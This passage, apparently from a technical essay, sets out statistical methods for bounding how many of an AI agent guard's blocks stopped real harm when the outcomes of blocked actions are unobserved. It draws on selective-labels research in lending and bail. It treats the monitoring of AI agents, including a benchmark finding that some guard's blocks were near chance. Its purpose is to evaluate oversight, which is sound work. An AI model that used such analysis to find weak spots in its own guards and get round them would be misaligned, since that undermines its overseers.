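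An incomplete audit also shifts the bounds on precision. If the operator had found only four in five of the harmful destructive commands that ran, the true rate of harmful commands among those executed destructive commands would be 12.5%, and precision would be between 10% and 50%. An operator with limited time should therefore check the 1,200 executed destructive commands thoroughly before looking at the other 97,800 actions.

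The assumptions also affect which blocked actions are worth settling. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which bounds the risk of extreme losses when some outcomes are missing, ranks missing outcomes by how much ambiguity each would remove relative to its cost. With the ratio between 1 and 5 for both kinds of block, each unsettled destructive command widens the interval about 125 times as much as each of the other blocks, so the evaluator should settle destructive commands first. The order reverses if the evaluator drops the limit for the other 200 blocks, because each of those can then be harmful with any probability from 0 to 100%, while the range for a destructive command is still 10% to 50%.

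Other evidence can contradict the limit. The experiment with a looser guard put precision between 50% and 70%, above the 8% to 40% range. An operator with that result would have to conclude that a ratio of 5 is too low for at least one kind of action. If the ratio is the same for both kinds, it would have to be between about 6.2 and 8.7.

### A framework for many features

With two kinds of action, an evaluator can calculate the bounds by hand. The framework of Rambachan and colleagues extends the calculation to data with many features. For every combination of features x, it defines the gap

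δ(x) = p(x) − e(x)

Here p(x) and e(x) are the harm rates among blocked and executed cases with features x, and the gap between them is δ(x) = p(x) − e(x). The analyst chooses a lower and an upper limit for this gap. Setting both limits to zero assumes that the blocked and executed cases do not differ in unrecorded ways. Limits of −e(x) and 1 − e(x) rule nothing out and give the worst-case bounds. If the outcome ratio p(x)/e(x) is at most G, the upper limit is (G − 1) × e(x). Block precision is the average of e(x) + δ(x) over the blocked actions, and this calculation gave the range of 8% to 40% for the split log.

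The analyst can also derive the limits from data. One pair comes from random assignment to stricter and looser guards. Another comes from a proxy outcome, a substitute measure that exists for every case. For example, a mortgage lender may not know whether a refused applicant would have defaulted on the mortgage, but may know whether that person defaulted on a credit card. Rambachan and colleagues assume that the proxy matches the true outcome as often among refused cases as among accepted ones.

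An operator's proxy could be a language model's label of each action as harmful or harmless. Suppose the labels are correct for 90% of executed actions, and the model labels 60% of blocked actions harmful. If the labels are also correct for 90% of blocked actions, the formula gives a floor of |1 − 0.9 − 0.6| and a ceiling of 1 − |0.9 − 0.6|, so precision is between 50% and 70%. Equal accuracy on blocked and executed actions is the weak assumption here, as it is for any model used as a judge.

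The framework's definition of precision differs slightly from block precision. It is the share of harmful cases among those that a new algorithm would flag for scoring above some threshold. Past decision makers will have let some of those cases through, so some of the outcomes are known. For example, a new rule that flagged every destructive command in the invented log would flag 2,000 actions. Of the 1,200 that ran, 120 were harmful, and between 80 and 400 of the 800 blocked ones would have been. The rule's precision is therefore between 10% and 26%. This interval is much narrower than the existing guard's 8% to 40% because only two-fifths of the outcomes are missing.

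Tables become impractical when the data have dozens of features, so Rambachan and colleagues use machine learning to estimate the harm rate among accepted cases and the chance of acceptance for each combination of features. They train these models on one part of the data and use another part to calculate the bounds. A correction makes the remaining error depend on the product of the two models' errors, which is small if both are fairly accurate. In simulations with 5,000 cases and 500 features, the error in their upper bound on individual risk was 1.9% larger than that of an ideal procedure that used the true values of both quantities, compared with 18.4% larger for a simpler method without the correction.

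### What the framework found in bank loans

Rambachan and colleagues applied the framework to 372,346 personal loan applications that Commonwealth Bank of Australia received between July 2017 and July 2019. The bank funded about a third of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The researchers assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as funded ones with the same recorded features, and then varied how much more likely they could be.

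The first analysis compared individual predictions from an ordinary credit score, trained only on funded loans, with those from a cautious score that uses the highest default risk consistent with a ratio of 2. If the bank funded only the least risky third of applications, switching from one score to the other would change the decision for 10.1% of all applicants.

They then evaluated an ordinary score they had built from the bank's funded loans. One measure was the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Another was the AUC, the ranking measure from the ECG study, on which guessing scores 0.5.

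| Measure | No unrecorded differences | With unrecorded differences |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.143 | 0.138 to 0.182 (ratio up to 2) |
| AUC | 0.637 | 0.575 to 0.705 (ratio up to 1.5) |

Even a modest ratio of 1.5 leaves it unclear whether this score is a poor one or a reasonably useful one.

The comparison between income groups was more robust. If there were no unrecorded differences, the mean squared error would be 0.169 for applicants below the median income, about 24% higher than the 0.136 for those above it. The intervals for the two groups start to overlap only when the ratio reaches 1.69, which is the breakdown value of the conclusion that the score is less accurate for poorer applicants. To dismiss that conclusion, a critic would have to argue that unfunded applicants may be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones.

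The AUC was slightly higher for the lower-income group, at 0.616 compared with 0.603, and with a ratio of 1.25 the two intervals were almost identical. The AUC therefore does not support the same conclusion.

A breakdown value is useful for guards too, because it lets the evaluator report a conclusion without choosing one parameter value. The claim that most blocks were mistaken holds until the ratio within each kind reaches about 6.2 in the split log, or until the ratio reaches 250 in the undivided log. The 6.2 figure is much easier to discuss with someone who knows the system.

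The bank results do not include bounds on precision, and a guard's log would be harder to analyze in this way. About 2,500 of the bank's funded loans defaulted, but the invented log has only 198 harmful actions that ran. A model trained on so few examples could not reliably estimate harm rates for many kinds of action, so an evaluator may do better with a handful of kinds chosen by people who know the system.

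### The same check in bail decisions

Researchers used limits on the outcome ratio informally before this framework existed. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) examined whether an algorithm could improve on judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial. Each decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released.

Missing outcomes matter here mainly when the algorithm would release someone whom a judge jailed. If the judge noticed something worrying in court that is not in the data, the jailed defendant may be a greater risk than a released defendant with the same record. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore repeated their evaluation under different assumptions about how much the rate of failing to appear in court could differ between jailed and released defendants. Rambachan and colleagues present their outcome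 ratio as a formal version of this check.

The study also used a technique called contraction, which relies on differences between judges. The analyst starts with the defendants whom lenient judges released and has the algorithm choose some of them to jail, until it jails as many people as a stricter judge does. Because these defendants all went free, the analyst knows what each did after release. Guerdan and colleagues point out that the technique works only if judges differ in how many people they release.

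The experiment with a looser guard uses the same idea, and it needs no sensitivity parameter for the 800 blocks where the two guards disagree. For the 200 actions that both guards block, the evaluator would still need a limit like the one Kleinberg and colleagues varied.

### Conclusions that hold without a limit

Some questions can be answered even with no limit on how much blocked and executed actions differ. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study whether a deployed algorithm could be replaced by one that is more accurate for two groups of people and at least as fair. Algorithms that cannot be improved in this way form what they call the fairness-accuracy frontier. Missing outcomes make it hard to tell whether an algorithm is on the frontier, because they affect the measured accuracy of that algorithm and of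 every alternative.

Liu and colleagues fill in each missing outcome with whatever the deployed algorithm predicted, so the algorithm counts as correct in all of those cases. If an alternative is still more accurate for both groups and no less fair, it is better whatever the missing outcomes really are. They also show how to construct the alternative with the largest guaranteed improvement. The result applies when accuracy is the share of correct decisions and fairness means that both groups receive a given decision at similar rates. The data must also contain observed outcomes of both types for practically every combination of features.

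The same reasoning applies to the invented log if we ignore the two groups. Consider a rule that blocks every destructive command and lets everything else run. Suppose, in the rule's favour, that all 800 destructive commands already blocked in the log were harmful. Then 920 of the 2,000 destructive commands are harmful, and the rule blocks 1,080 harmless ones. Letting all 2,000 run would cause 920 mistakes, so the rule makes at least 160 more mistakes than letting them run, whatever we assume about the blocked actions.

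This guarantee depends on treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Few operators would accept that, since a destroyed branch is usually worse than an interruption. If letting a harmful command run is more than about 1.2 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, which policy is better depends on the missing outcomes.

A sensitivity limit then becomes useful again. With an outcome ratio between 1 and 5, between 200 and 520 of the 2,000 destructive commands are harmful. Letting them all run is better if a harmful command is less than about 2.8 times as bad as a mistaken block, and blocking them all is better if it is more than 9 times as bad. Between those values, the better choice depends on how many of the commands are actually harmful.

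## Bounds when a guard blocks every action of a kind

Sensitivity models compare blocked actions with executed actions of the same kind, but some guards block every action of a kind, which leaves no executed ones for comparison. For example, a guard might give every proposed action a risk score from 0 to 1 and block anything that scores 0.9 or more. If this guard produced the invented log, all 1,000 blocked actions scored at least 0.9 and all 99,000 executed ones scored less.

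The outcome ratio is then undefined for the blocked scores, because no action with a score of 0.95 ever ran. Models that limit how much the odds of execution differ between harmful and harmless actions also fail to bound precision, because above the threshold those odds are zero for both. Cui and Li (2025) explain in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* that the marginal sensitivity model requires overlap, the condition that actions of every recorded kind are sometimes executed.

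If the log includes the score, the analyst knows everything that determined the guard's decision, so there is no unmeasured confounding. The difficulty is that the log has no outcomes for actions that scored above 0.9. Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, notes that such gaps are common because deployed systems often follow hard eligibility rules or safety constraints.

### What remains without overlap

The worst-case bounds still hold because they need no comparison group, but they only place block precision between 0 and 100%. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) derives similar bounds for the average effect of a treatment. It estimates the effect where overlap holds and uses worst-case bounds elsewhere, so the interval's width equals the share of cases without overlap.

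The method also covers kinds of action that the guard almost always blocks. If users overrode ten of 1,000 blocks, an estimate for the other 990 would be based on those ten outcomes. An analyst can instead treat all 1,000 actions as blocked, which gives a wider but more stable interval.

A narrower bound requires extrapolation. The harm rate might stay at 8% for all scores above 0.9, or it might climb to 100% by 0.95, and both would produce the same log. Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this point in *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*. The data determine an average outcome only if the analyst's assumptions rule out at least one of any two explanations that predict the same records but different averages.

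Some methods avoid extrapolating by changing the question. Cui and Li estimate an average that gives most weight to cases that could have been treated either way and none to cases whose treatment was certain. A fixed threshold makes every action's treatment certain, so the average would include no actions. Tamano's method instead groups cases by an earlier context, such as the state of a session several steps before the decision. Similar sessions may later lead to both blocked and executed actions. But the method needs a model of harm whose errors do not depend on the current context among cases with the same earlier context and decision. For a guard, a model fitted to low-scoring actions would have to be wrong by the same amount for high-scoring ones, which is hard to believe when the command itself creates the danger.

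Researchers who study courts have faced the same gap. Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, receive a risk assessment that adds up points for a defendant's age, charges and record, and warns of violent crime if the total reaches 4. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) used 1,891 cases to look for a better rule. The existing rule always gave the same warning to defendants with the same relevant history, so any new rule had to rest on extrapolation. The researchers chose the rule with the best guaranteed result. They could safely relax the warning only if they gave little weight to a new violent crime. When they gave it a lot of weight, their method kept the existing rule.

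### Limiting how quickly harm can change

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy Evaluation Beyond Overlap*, use a similar assumption to evaluate one policy from data collected under another. They split the estimate into a part with overlap, which the data determine, and a part without overlap, which they bound. For the threshold guard, the part with overlap is the 0.198% of proposed actions that ran and did harm, and the part without overlap is the block rate multiplied by precision.

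The bound on the second part assumes that similar actions are similarly likely to do harm. Let μ(x) be the probability that an action with features x would do harm if it ran, and let d(x, x′) be the distance between two actions. For every pair of actions,

|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. L is the steepest slope the evaluator allows and is unrelated to the L in the marginal sensitivity model.

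In the invented log, let the distance between two actions be the difference between their scores. Suppose the harm rate is 8% just below a score of 0.9, and the blocked actions' scores are spread evenly from 0.9 to 1.0. If L is 5, the harm rate can change by at most 5 percentage points for each 0.01 of score. It is therefore at most 33% at a score of 0.95 and at most 58% at 1.0, and the upper bound averages 33% across all the blocks. The rate could also fall from 8% to zero by a score of 0.916, so the lower bound averages 0.6%. Precision is therefore between 0.6% and 33%.

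If L is 15, the ceiling reaches 100% at a score of about 0.961, and precision is between 0.2% and 72%.

The result also depends on where the blocked scores lie. As long as the ceiling stays below 100%, the upper bound on precision is 8% plus L times the blocked scores' average distance from the threshold. If the blocked scores were spread between 0.98 and 1.0 instead, an L of 5 would give an upper bound of 53%.

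### Why the calculation has a simple formula

With several features, the bounds come from a linear program, which maximizes or minimizes a sum subject to linear limits. Each blocked action's harm probability is an unknown between 0 and 1, and each executed action's is fixed at its estimate. The program finds the lowest and highest possible average harm probability for the blocked actions, provided that no two actions' harm probabilities differ by more than L times the distance between the actions.

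The invented log has about five billion pairs of actions, and each pair adds a limit. Khan and colleagues show that most of these limits are redundant. The ceiling for a blocked action i is the lowest value that any executed action j allows:

ceiling for i = the smaller of 1 and the minimum over j of [μ(x<sub>j</sub>) + L × d(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>)]

The floor is the larger of 0 and the maximum over j of μ(x<sub>j</sub>) − L × d(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>). The bounds on precision are the average floor and the average ceiling.

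The evaluator only has to compare each blocked action with the executed ones. Limits between two blocked actions can be ignored because of the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For example, with an L of 5 and a rate of 8% at the threshold, the ceiling is 18% for a blocked action at 0.92 and 38% for one at 0.96. Calculating the second ceiling through the action at 0.92 adds 20 points to 18%, which also gives 38%. With more than one feature, the detour is usually longer, so the indirect limit is looser. Comparing each blocked action with only the nearest executed one is faster and gives a valid interval, but the interval may be wider than necessary.

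The formula requires the estimated harm rates among executed actions to also stay within the limit. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend estimating them with a smooth model rather than a decision tree, whose predictions jump from one value to another.

Khan and colleagues' method treats each decision separately, which suits a definition of harm that concerns one action at one step. Saravanan and Salla's *Bellman–Whitney Envelopes* extends it to sequences of decisions, where an action missing from the log may lead to situations that are also missing from it. For a single step, the two methods give the same interval.

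### Assuming that harm never falls as the score rises

The lower bounds of these intervals are weak because a limit on slope lets the harm rate fall as fast as it rises. If an evaluator is willing to assume that actions with higher scores are, on average, at least as likely to do harm, then every blocked action has a harm rate of at least 8%, and so does the group as a whole.

| Assumption | Block precision | Recall |
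|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% | 0 to 83.5% |
| Harm never falls as the score rises | 8% to 100% | 29% to 83.5% |
| L = 15 | 0.2% to 72% | 1% to 78% |
| L = 15, and harm never falls | 8% to 72% | 29% to 78% |
| L = 5 | 0.6% to 33% | 3% to 63% |
| L = 5, and harm never falls | 8% to 33% | 29% to 63% |

Economists have used two versions of this assumption. In *Monotone Treatment Response*, Manski (1997) studied what follows if a change in treatment can move each individual's outcome in only one direction, and applied the idea to demand. In a study of schooling, the assumption would mean that nobody earns less by staying in school longer.

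In the working paper *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling* (1998; final version 2000), Manski and Pepper compare groups instead. They assume that people with higher aptitude test scores would earn at least as much on average as people with lower scores if both groups had the same schooling. In *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* (2008), they note that their results apply directly to missing outcomes and warn against confusing the two assumptions.

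The version about groups is the one that applies to a guard. The score is only the guard's assessment, so raising it would not make an action more dangerous, but actions with high scores may be more dangerous on average than actions with low ones. In the 1998 paper, the assumption about test scores did little to narrow the bounds on its own but made them fairly tight when combined with other assumptions. Similarly, in the table, monotonicity alone leaves a range of 92 points, and adding a slope limit of 5 reduces it to 25.

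The assumption can still be wrong. Auto mode's blocks were no better than chance in Ji and colleagues' benchmark, and a guard whose blocks are that uninformative may well have equally uninformative scores.

The simple formula can also fail when monotonicity is combined with a slope limit and there are several features. Khan and colleagues give a counterexample, illustrated here with numbers from the invented log. An executed action has a harm rate of 8%. Blocked action A is higher on both risk features, so its rate is at least 8%. Blocked action B is higher on one feature but lower on the other, so monotonicity does not rank it against the executed action. If B is 0.03 away from the executed action, an L of 5 gives it no useful floor. But if B is 0.01 away from A, its rate must be at least 3%. The bound on one blocked action now depends on another blocked action, so the evaluator has to solve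 the linear program numerically.

### Experiments with known answers

Khan and colleagues tested the slope limit on real datasets with gaps they created themselves, so they could check the bounds against the missing outcomes. The first dataset, Yeast, has 1,299 examples in four classes, each example described by eight measurements. The policy under evaluation guesses the class and scores a point if it is right. The policy that collected the data was the same, except that it never guessed a class the model gave less than a 5% chance.

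The researchers drew repeated samples of 10,000 and counted how often the interval contained the true value, with a tolerance of 0.01.

| Slope limit L | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 98.0% |
| 5 | 98.4% |
| None (worst-case bounds) | 99.2% |

The two smallest limits failed because the fitted model usually changed faster than they allowed, even where outcomes existed, so the program had no solution. In samples of 1,000, even the worst-case interval contained the true value only 75% of the time, because these intervals do not account for sampling error. The usual ways of adding a margin of error do not work under a slope limit, and Khan and colleagues leave that problem open.

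In a separate comparison, intervals based on Ben-Michael and colleagues' method were 43% to 58% wider. The method adds caution that is useful for choosing a safe policy but makes the bounds wider than necessary for evaluating one.

The second dataset records which randomly chosen news articles Yahoo showed on its front page in May 2009 and whether visitors clicked. Khan and colleagues used one hour of this data to simulate a cautious policy. If a visitor seemed unlikely to click, the policy showed only articles from the more promising half. They then used the cautious policy's data to evaluate four less restrictive policies. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of cases had no overlap.

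With L = 1, the intervals were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case intervals. A model that simply extrapolated gave too high a click rate, which the bounds corrected.

Someone evaluating a guard should not expect the same improvement. Click rates probably change gradually from one type of visitor to the next, whereas an operator sets a threshold where they expect harm to become common. Precision also concerns only the blocked actions, which all lack overlap when the threshold is fixed. In the invented log, an L of 5 narrows the precision interval by 68%, but an L of 15 narrows it by only 28%.

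### Testing the slope limit

Executed actions can show that a slope limit is too low, as they did in the Yeast experiment. Suppose the invented log has these harm rates below the threshold.

| Score | Ran | Did harm | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | 98,300 | 157 | 0.16% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 300 | 21 | 7% |

Between the last two rows, the harm rate rises by 2 percentage points over a score difference of 0.05, a slope of 0.4. A straight line through these two rows reaches 8% at a score of 0.9. If the slope above the threshold never exceeded 0.4 either, precision would be between 6% and 10%.

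Nothing in the log supports that last step. Khan and colleagues stress that the steepest slope in the observed region is only a lower limit on L, because outcomes may change much faster outside that region. An L of 5 already allows a slope more than 12 times as steep as the observed one, but L would have to be about 10.6 for precision to reach 60%.

The observed slope is also uncertain because there are so few harmful actions. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.1, so we can't confirm from these two rows that harm rises with the score. The 8% estimate has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, and any error in it shifts the ceiling on precision by the same amount. A regression discontinuity analysis, which compares cases on either side of a cutoff, would also give information only about actions right at the threshold.

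Outcomes from above the threshold are a much stronger test. If a random audit of 100 blocks finds that 60 were harmful, precision is between about 51% and 69%. Even the low end is far above the 33% ceiling for an L of 5, after allowing for error in the 8%. Unless the auditors used a broader definition of harm, the harm rate must rise more steeply than L allows somewhere above 0.9. A result of 20% would be consistent with an L of 5 but not confirm it, because the rate could still jump at one score and stay flat elsewhere.

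The audit also gives a narrower interval than the slope limit does. The smoothness assumption is therefore most useful for blocks that nobody can audit, and its failure in a test on auditable blocks is a reason to distrust it for the others too.

An operator could also raise the threshold to 0.95 in some randomly chosen sandboxed sessions. Suppose the harm rate in those sessions rises steadily from 8% at a score of 0.9 to 25% at 0.95. With an L of 5, precision is then between 14.5% and 27%. These bounds are narrower than they would be without the sessions, because outcomes are known for half of the blocked score range and the remaining scores are closer to one with a known harm rate. If the harm rate never falls as the score rises, precision is at least 21%.

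Khan and colleagues suggest asking how large L could be before a decision would change, rather than committing to one value of L in advance. In the invented log, the claim that most blocks were mistaken holds until L reaches 8.4, the claim's breakdown value. An evaluator can then ask people who know the system whether harm could plausibly rise by more than 8.4 points for every 0.01 of score.

### Which actions are close together

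That question is hard to answer because a unit of score has no fixed meaning. Classifiers often give many actions scores close to 1. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, so an L of 5 limits the difference in their harm rates to 4.5 percentage points. But the second score implies odds of harm about ten times as high as the first. If the evaluator measured distance in log-odds, the two actions would be much farther apart, and the same L would allow a much larger difference in their harm rates. Monotonicity does not have this weakness because rescaling the scores leaves their order unchanged.

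Actions with similar scores may also be of different kinds. If most actions scoring just below 0.9 are edits to configuration files and most of those just above it are deletions on a shared server, the harm rate could jump at the threshold. An evaluator could compare blocked deletions only with executed deletions, but few executed deletions may have scores near 0.9.

The text of a command is a worse basis for distance. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, `git branch -d` refuses to delete a branch whose work has not been merged, while `git branch -D` deletes it anyway. The two commands differ only in the case of one letter, so a slope limit based on the number of differing characters would have to be very large to allow for such different outcomes, and would then rule out almost nothing. Khan and colleagues warn similarly about distances that count differing categories,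 since average outcomes in two categories may have little in common.

A distance based on what an action would affect is easier to defend. It might include how many files the command would delete, whether backups exist and how many people use the server. But each added feature tends to increase the distance between actions, which loosens the bounds. Added features also make the harm rates harder to estimate. By Khan and colleagues' formula for the best achievable accuracy, halving the mean squared error takes about three times as much data with one feature but 64 times as much with ten.

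Some rules leave no meaningful distance between executed and blocked actions. For example, many of POLAR's blocks stopped actions with effects outside the system, such as sending a message. A message is either sent or not, so executed actions can't come gradually closer to sending one. For those blocks, the evaluator has to determine individual outcomes or accept a precision range of 0 to 100%.

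## From the number of harmful blocks to the harm prevented

Block precision gives equal weight to every harmful action, whether it would have wiped a production database or set someone's work back by an hour. To find how much harm the blocks prevented, the evaluator also needs the severity of each blocked action, which nobody observed either.

Suppose the evaluator rates harm from 0 to 10, where 0 means no harm. Each of the 1,000 blocks in the invented log may have prevented harm rated anywhere from 0 to 10, so based on the log alone, the total severity prevented could be anywhere from 0 to 10,000. The experiment with a looser guard put precision between 50% and 70%, which means 500 to 700 harmful blocks. If every harmful action rates between 1 and 10, the total is at least 500 (500 actions rated 1) and at most 7,000 (700 actions rated 10). The experiment narrowed the range for precision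 by 80% but the range for severity by only 35%.

### How far each action could reach

Reading the blocked commands can lower the upper bound. *Ajar* (2026), which scores defences for AI agents, sorts tool calls into five tiers by whether their effects can be undone and how far they reach. A score that didn't weight calls this way would reward a defence that stopped the less harmful calls and let the more harmful ones through.

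The evaluator can use the same two properties to set a maximum severity for each blocked action.

| Furthest the action could reach | Blocks | Highest possible severity |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own files | 700 | 3 |
| A shared server | 250 | 6 |
| Production systems or the public internet | 50 | 10 |

If 700 blocks were harmful, the worst case now consists of all 50 actions in the last row, all 250 in the middle row and 400 from the first. Their severities add up to 3,200, so the total is between 500 and 3,200 instead of 500 and 7,000. The maximum severities are assumptions, and some may be too low. For example, an overwritten file on a user's machine might hold the only key to a production system.

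Adding up ratings also assumes that one harm rated 10 is as bad as ten harms rated 1. On a scale that Anthropic used to grade coding sessions, 10 is company-wide, irreversible harm such as leaking all of a company's source code, and 7 is production-level harm such as deleting rows from a live database. These descriptions rank harms but don't show how many lost rows equal one leak. In *R-BED*, a proposed framework for authorizing AI systems, Srivastava (2026) therefore advises against averaging such ratings and suggests instead estimating the chance that harm reaches a stated level. In the table, only 50 blocked actions could have reached severity 7, so the guard averted between 0 and 50 harms that serious.

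### Losses without a maximum

The total money saved has no upper bound if individual losses have no maximum, even when the evaluator knows exactly how many blocks were harmful. *Information Set Emulation* (2026), which addresses the same problem in medical records, gives three options: assume a maximum, clip the outcome at a level chosen in advance, or limit how common extreme values are. If the analyst clips losses at $1 million, every larger loss counts as $1 million, so the result is a bound on the clipped losses rather than on the money saved.

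Ma, Verchand and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data*, work out what a limit on the standard deviation achieves. If the evaluator has settled a share s of the blocks, and the standard deviation of losses across all blocks is at most σ, then the average loss across all blocks differs from the average among the settled ones by at most

σ × √((1 − s) / s)

Suppose the evaluator has settled 900 of the 1,000 blocks, found an average loss of $2,000 among them, and assumes that σ is at most $10,000. The average across all 1,000 blocks is then at most about $5,300. The 900 settled blocks account for $1.8 million, so the guard prevented between $1.8 million and about $5.3 million in losses.

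The evaluator has to justify the $10,000 limit from outside the data. Ma and colleagues prove that an interval valid for every distribution within the limit cannot become much narrower when the true losses are milder. Mild losses among the settled blocks are therefore no reason to report a narrower interval, since the large losses may be among the other 100.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* points out that bounding medians and other percentiles doesn't require a maximum loss. If 900 of 1,000 blocks are settled, the median loss across all 1,000 must lie between roughly the 44th and 56th percentiles of the settled losses, whatever the other 100 losses are. But the median is a poor guide to the total loss if a few blocks account for most of it.

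### When a few blocks decide the total

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 actions the guard blocked were harmful. 597 of them would have cost $1,000 each, and the other three would have cost $5 million each. The guard prevented about $15.6 million in losses, 96% of it by blocking those three actions. If the three had been harmless, the guard would have prevented about $0.6 million in losses, but its precision would have fallen only from 60% to 59.7%.

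A random audit gives a poor estimate for such a log. If the evaluator settles 100 blocks at random, there is a 73% chance that the sample will include none of the three, in which case the estimated total will be about $0.6 million. If the sample includes one of the three, scaling up by ten gives about $50 million. The evaluator should instead settle every block with a large possible loss and sample only from the rest.

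There is some reason to expect losses like these. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, warns that rare and severe events could come to dominate expected losses if little is done to control them. That is a forecast, but decentralized finance already has a record of losses. Some of its protocols give a few people emergency powers to freeze funds during a hack. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) finds that fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of the losses that such powers could have addressed. The paper also fits a power law to the losses and cites a p-value below 0.001 as support, although in a test of fit such a low value normally counts against the proposed distribution. The totals show that losses are concentrated whether or not the power law fits.

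### Blocks that do harm themselves

A block can also cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database. It has shut down the old one, and the guard blocks the command that would start the new one. The service stays down, although running the command would have been harmless.

Until now, prevented harm has meant the number or severity of the harmful actions that the guard blocked. That measure omits damage caused by interrupting work. It also counts harm as prevented when it happens anyway, for instance when the agent gets the same result with another command.

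To account for both, let w be the share of blocks that were followed by harm. Unlike p, the share of blocked actions that would have done harm if executed, w is observable, because the evaluator can check what happened after each block. The evaluator should use the same definition of harm as for executed actions and look for it over the same length of time. Suppose w is 5%.

Let j be the share of blocks where harm would have occurred either way. The block prevented harm in a share p − j of cases and caused it in a share w − j. Nobody can observe j, because it depends on two outcomes that never occur together for the same action. But it can't be larger than p or w, and it can't be so small that the shares add up to more than 100%:

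max(0, p + w − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(p, w)

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1940 and Maurice Fréchet in 1951. If precision is 60%, the two extremes are as follows.

| Share of blocks | No overlap (j = 0) | Full overlap (j = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm only if executed: the block prevented it | 60% | 55% |
| Harm either way | 0% | 5% |
| Harm only if blocked: the block caused it | 5% | 0% |
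| No harm either way | 35% | 40% |
| Prevented minus caused | 55 points | 55 points |

If precision is between 50% and 70%, the guard prevented harm in 45% to 70% of its blocks and caused harm in 0% to 5%. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) confirms that for yes-or-no outcomes like these, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds are the narrowest possible without further information. A guard that prevented harm in 70% of its blocks must also have caused harm in 5%, so the best figures for prevention and damage cannot occur together.

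The last row of the table is the same in both columns because j cancels out: (p − j) − (w − j) = p − w. The net reduction in harm is therefore between 45 and 65 percentage points, and the evaluator doesn't need to know how the two outcomes are related. The net reduction in total severity can also be bounded without that information, if the ratings can be added. If the harms that followed blocks had a total severity of 200, the net reduction would be between 300 and 6,800.

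An operator who cares only about the total needs only the net figure. The separate shares matter if different people bear the two kinds of harm, or if the operator wants to know whether some blocks should not have happened.

We can narrow the bounds on the separate shares by assuming that the two outcomes are positively correlated, as *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) does to tighten bounds on the share of people a treatment harms. Here, this means that harm is more likely to follow a block if the blocked action was harmful. Then j is at least p × w, so the guard caused harm in at most 2.5% of its blocks and prevented it in at most 66.5%. The assumption is reasonable if most of the harm after blocks comes from agents that try again, but wrong if most of it comes from interrupted migrations, where the blocked command was harmless.

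Dai and Wang's test of AgentGuard provides measured rates for the same calculation, although AgentGuard instructs the agent instead of blocking its actions. The coding agent behaved abnormally in 69.0% of runs without the instructions and 26.7% with them, a net reduction of 42.3 percentage points. The instructions therefore prevented abnormal behaviour in 42.3% to 69.0% of runs and caused it in 0% to 26.7%. They also raised the task completion rate from 21.7% to 35.0%, but in up to 21.7% of all runs they may have made the agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed.

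A guard's choice of which actions to block is also informative. Tabri (2026), in *Sharp Fréchet-Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation*, gives an example with two treatments, each of which half the population received. Half the population would do badly under the first treatment and half, not necessarily the same people, under the second. From this alone, anywhere from 0 to 50% of people would do badly under the first treatment but well under the second. Suppose 80% of the people in each group did badly under the treatment they received. Because that is far more than half, many people must have received the treatment that was worse for them, and the lower bound rises to 30%. Tabri assumes nothing about how people came to receive each treatment, but does require the rate of bad outcomes under each treatment for the whole population. For a guard, an experiment can measure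 the total harm rate, and the precision of the blocks can then be calculated from the log, which is why the calculation above could focus on blocked actions.

### Splitting the blocks by kind

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the narrowest possible bounds on the share of people whom a change harms. An average can hide this share. If 50% of users click on the old version of a website and 50% click on the new one when each version is shown to everyone, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over half the users and lost the other half.

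Kallus applies the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds separately to each group of people with the same recorded features and averages the results. For a guard, let p(x) and w(x) be the two harm rates among blocks of kind x. The share of blocks that caused harm is at least the average of max(0, w(x) − p(x)) and at most the average of min(w(x), 1 − p(x)).

Suppose an audit of the invented log finds that 100 of the blocks interrupted a database migration.

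| | Blocks | Harmful if executed | Followed by harm | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration steps | 100 | 10 | 40 | 30 to 40 |
| Everything else | 900 | 590 | 10 | 0 to 10 |
| All blocks | 1,000 | 600 | 50 | 30 to 50 |

Without the split, the number of blocks that caused harm could be from 0 to 50. The split lets the evaluator be sure that at least 30 blocks caused harm, because harm followed 40 of the blocked migration steps and at most 10 of those would have been harmful anyway. It also narrows the range for the number of blocks that prevented harm from 550–600 to 580–600.

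Kallus found a similar result in data on unemployed people in France, who received standard benefits, publicly run counselling or privately run counselling. Replacing the private programme with the public one would slightly increase the share of people who found work within six months. If people's recorded features were ignored, the data were consistent with this change harming nobody. When the features were included, the lower bound on the share harmed was above zero even after allowing for sampling error, so some people would have found work under the private programme but not under the public one. The features predicted employment only weakly, and the bounds stayed wide.

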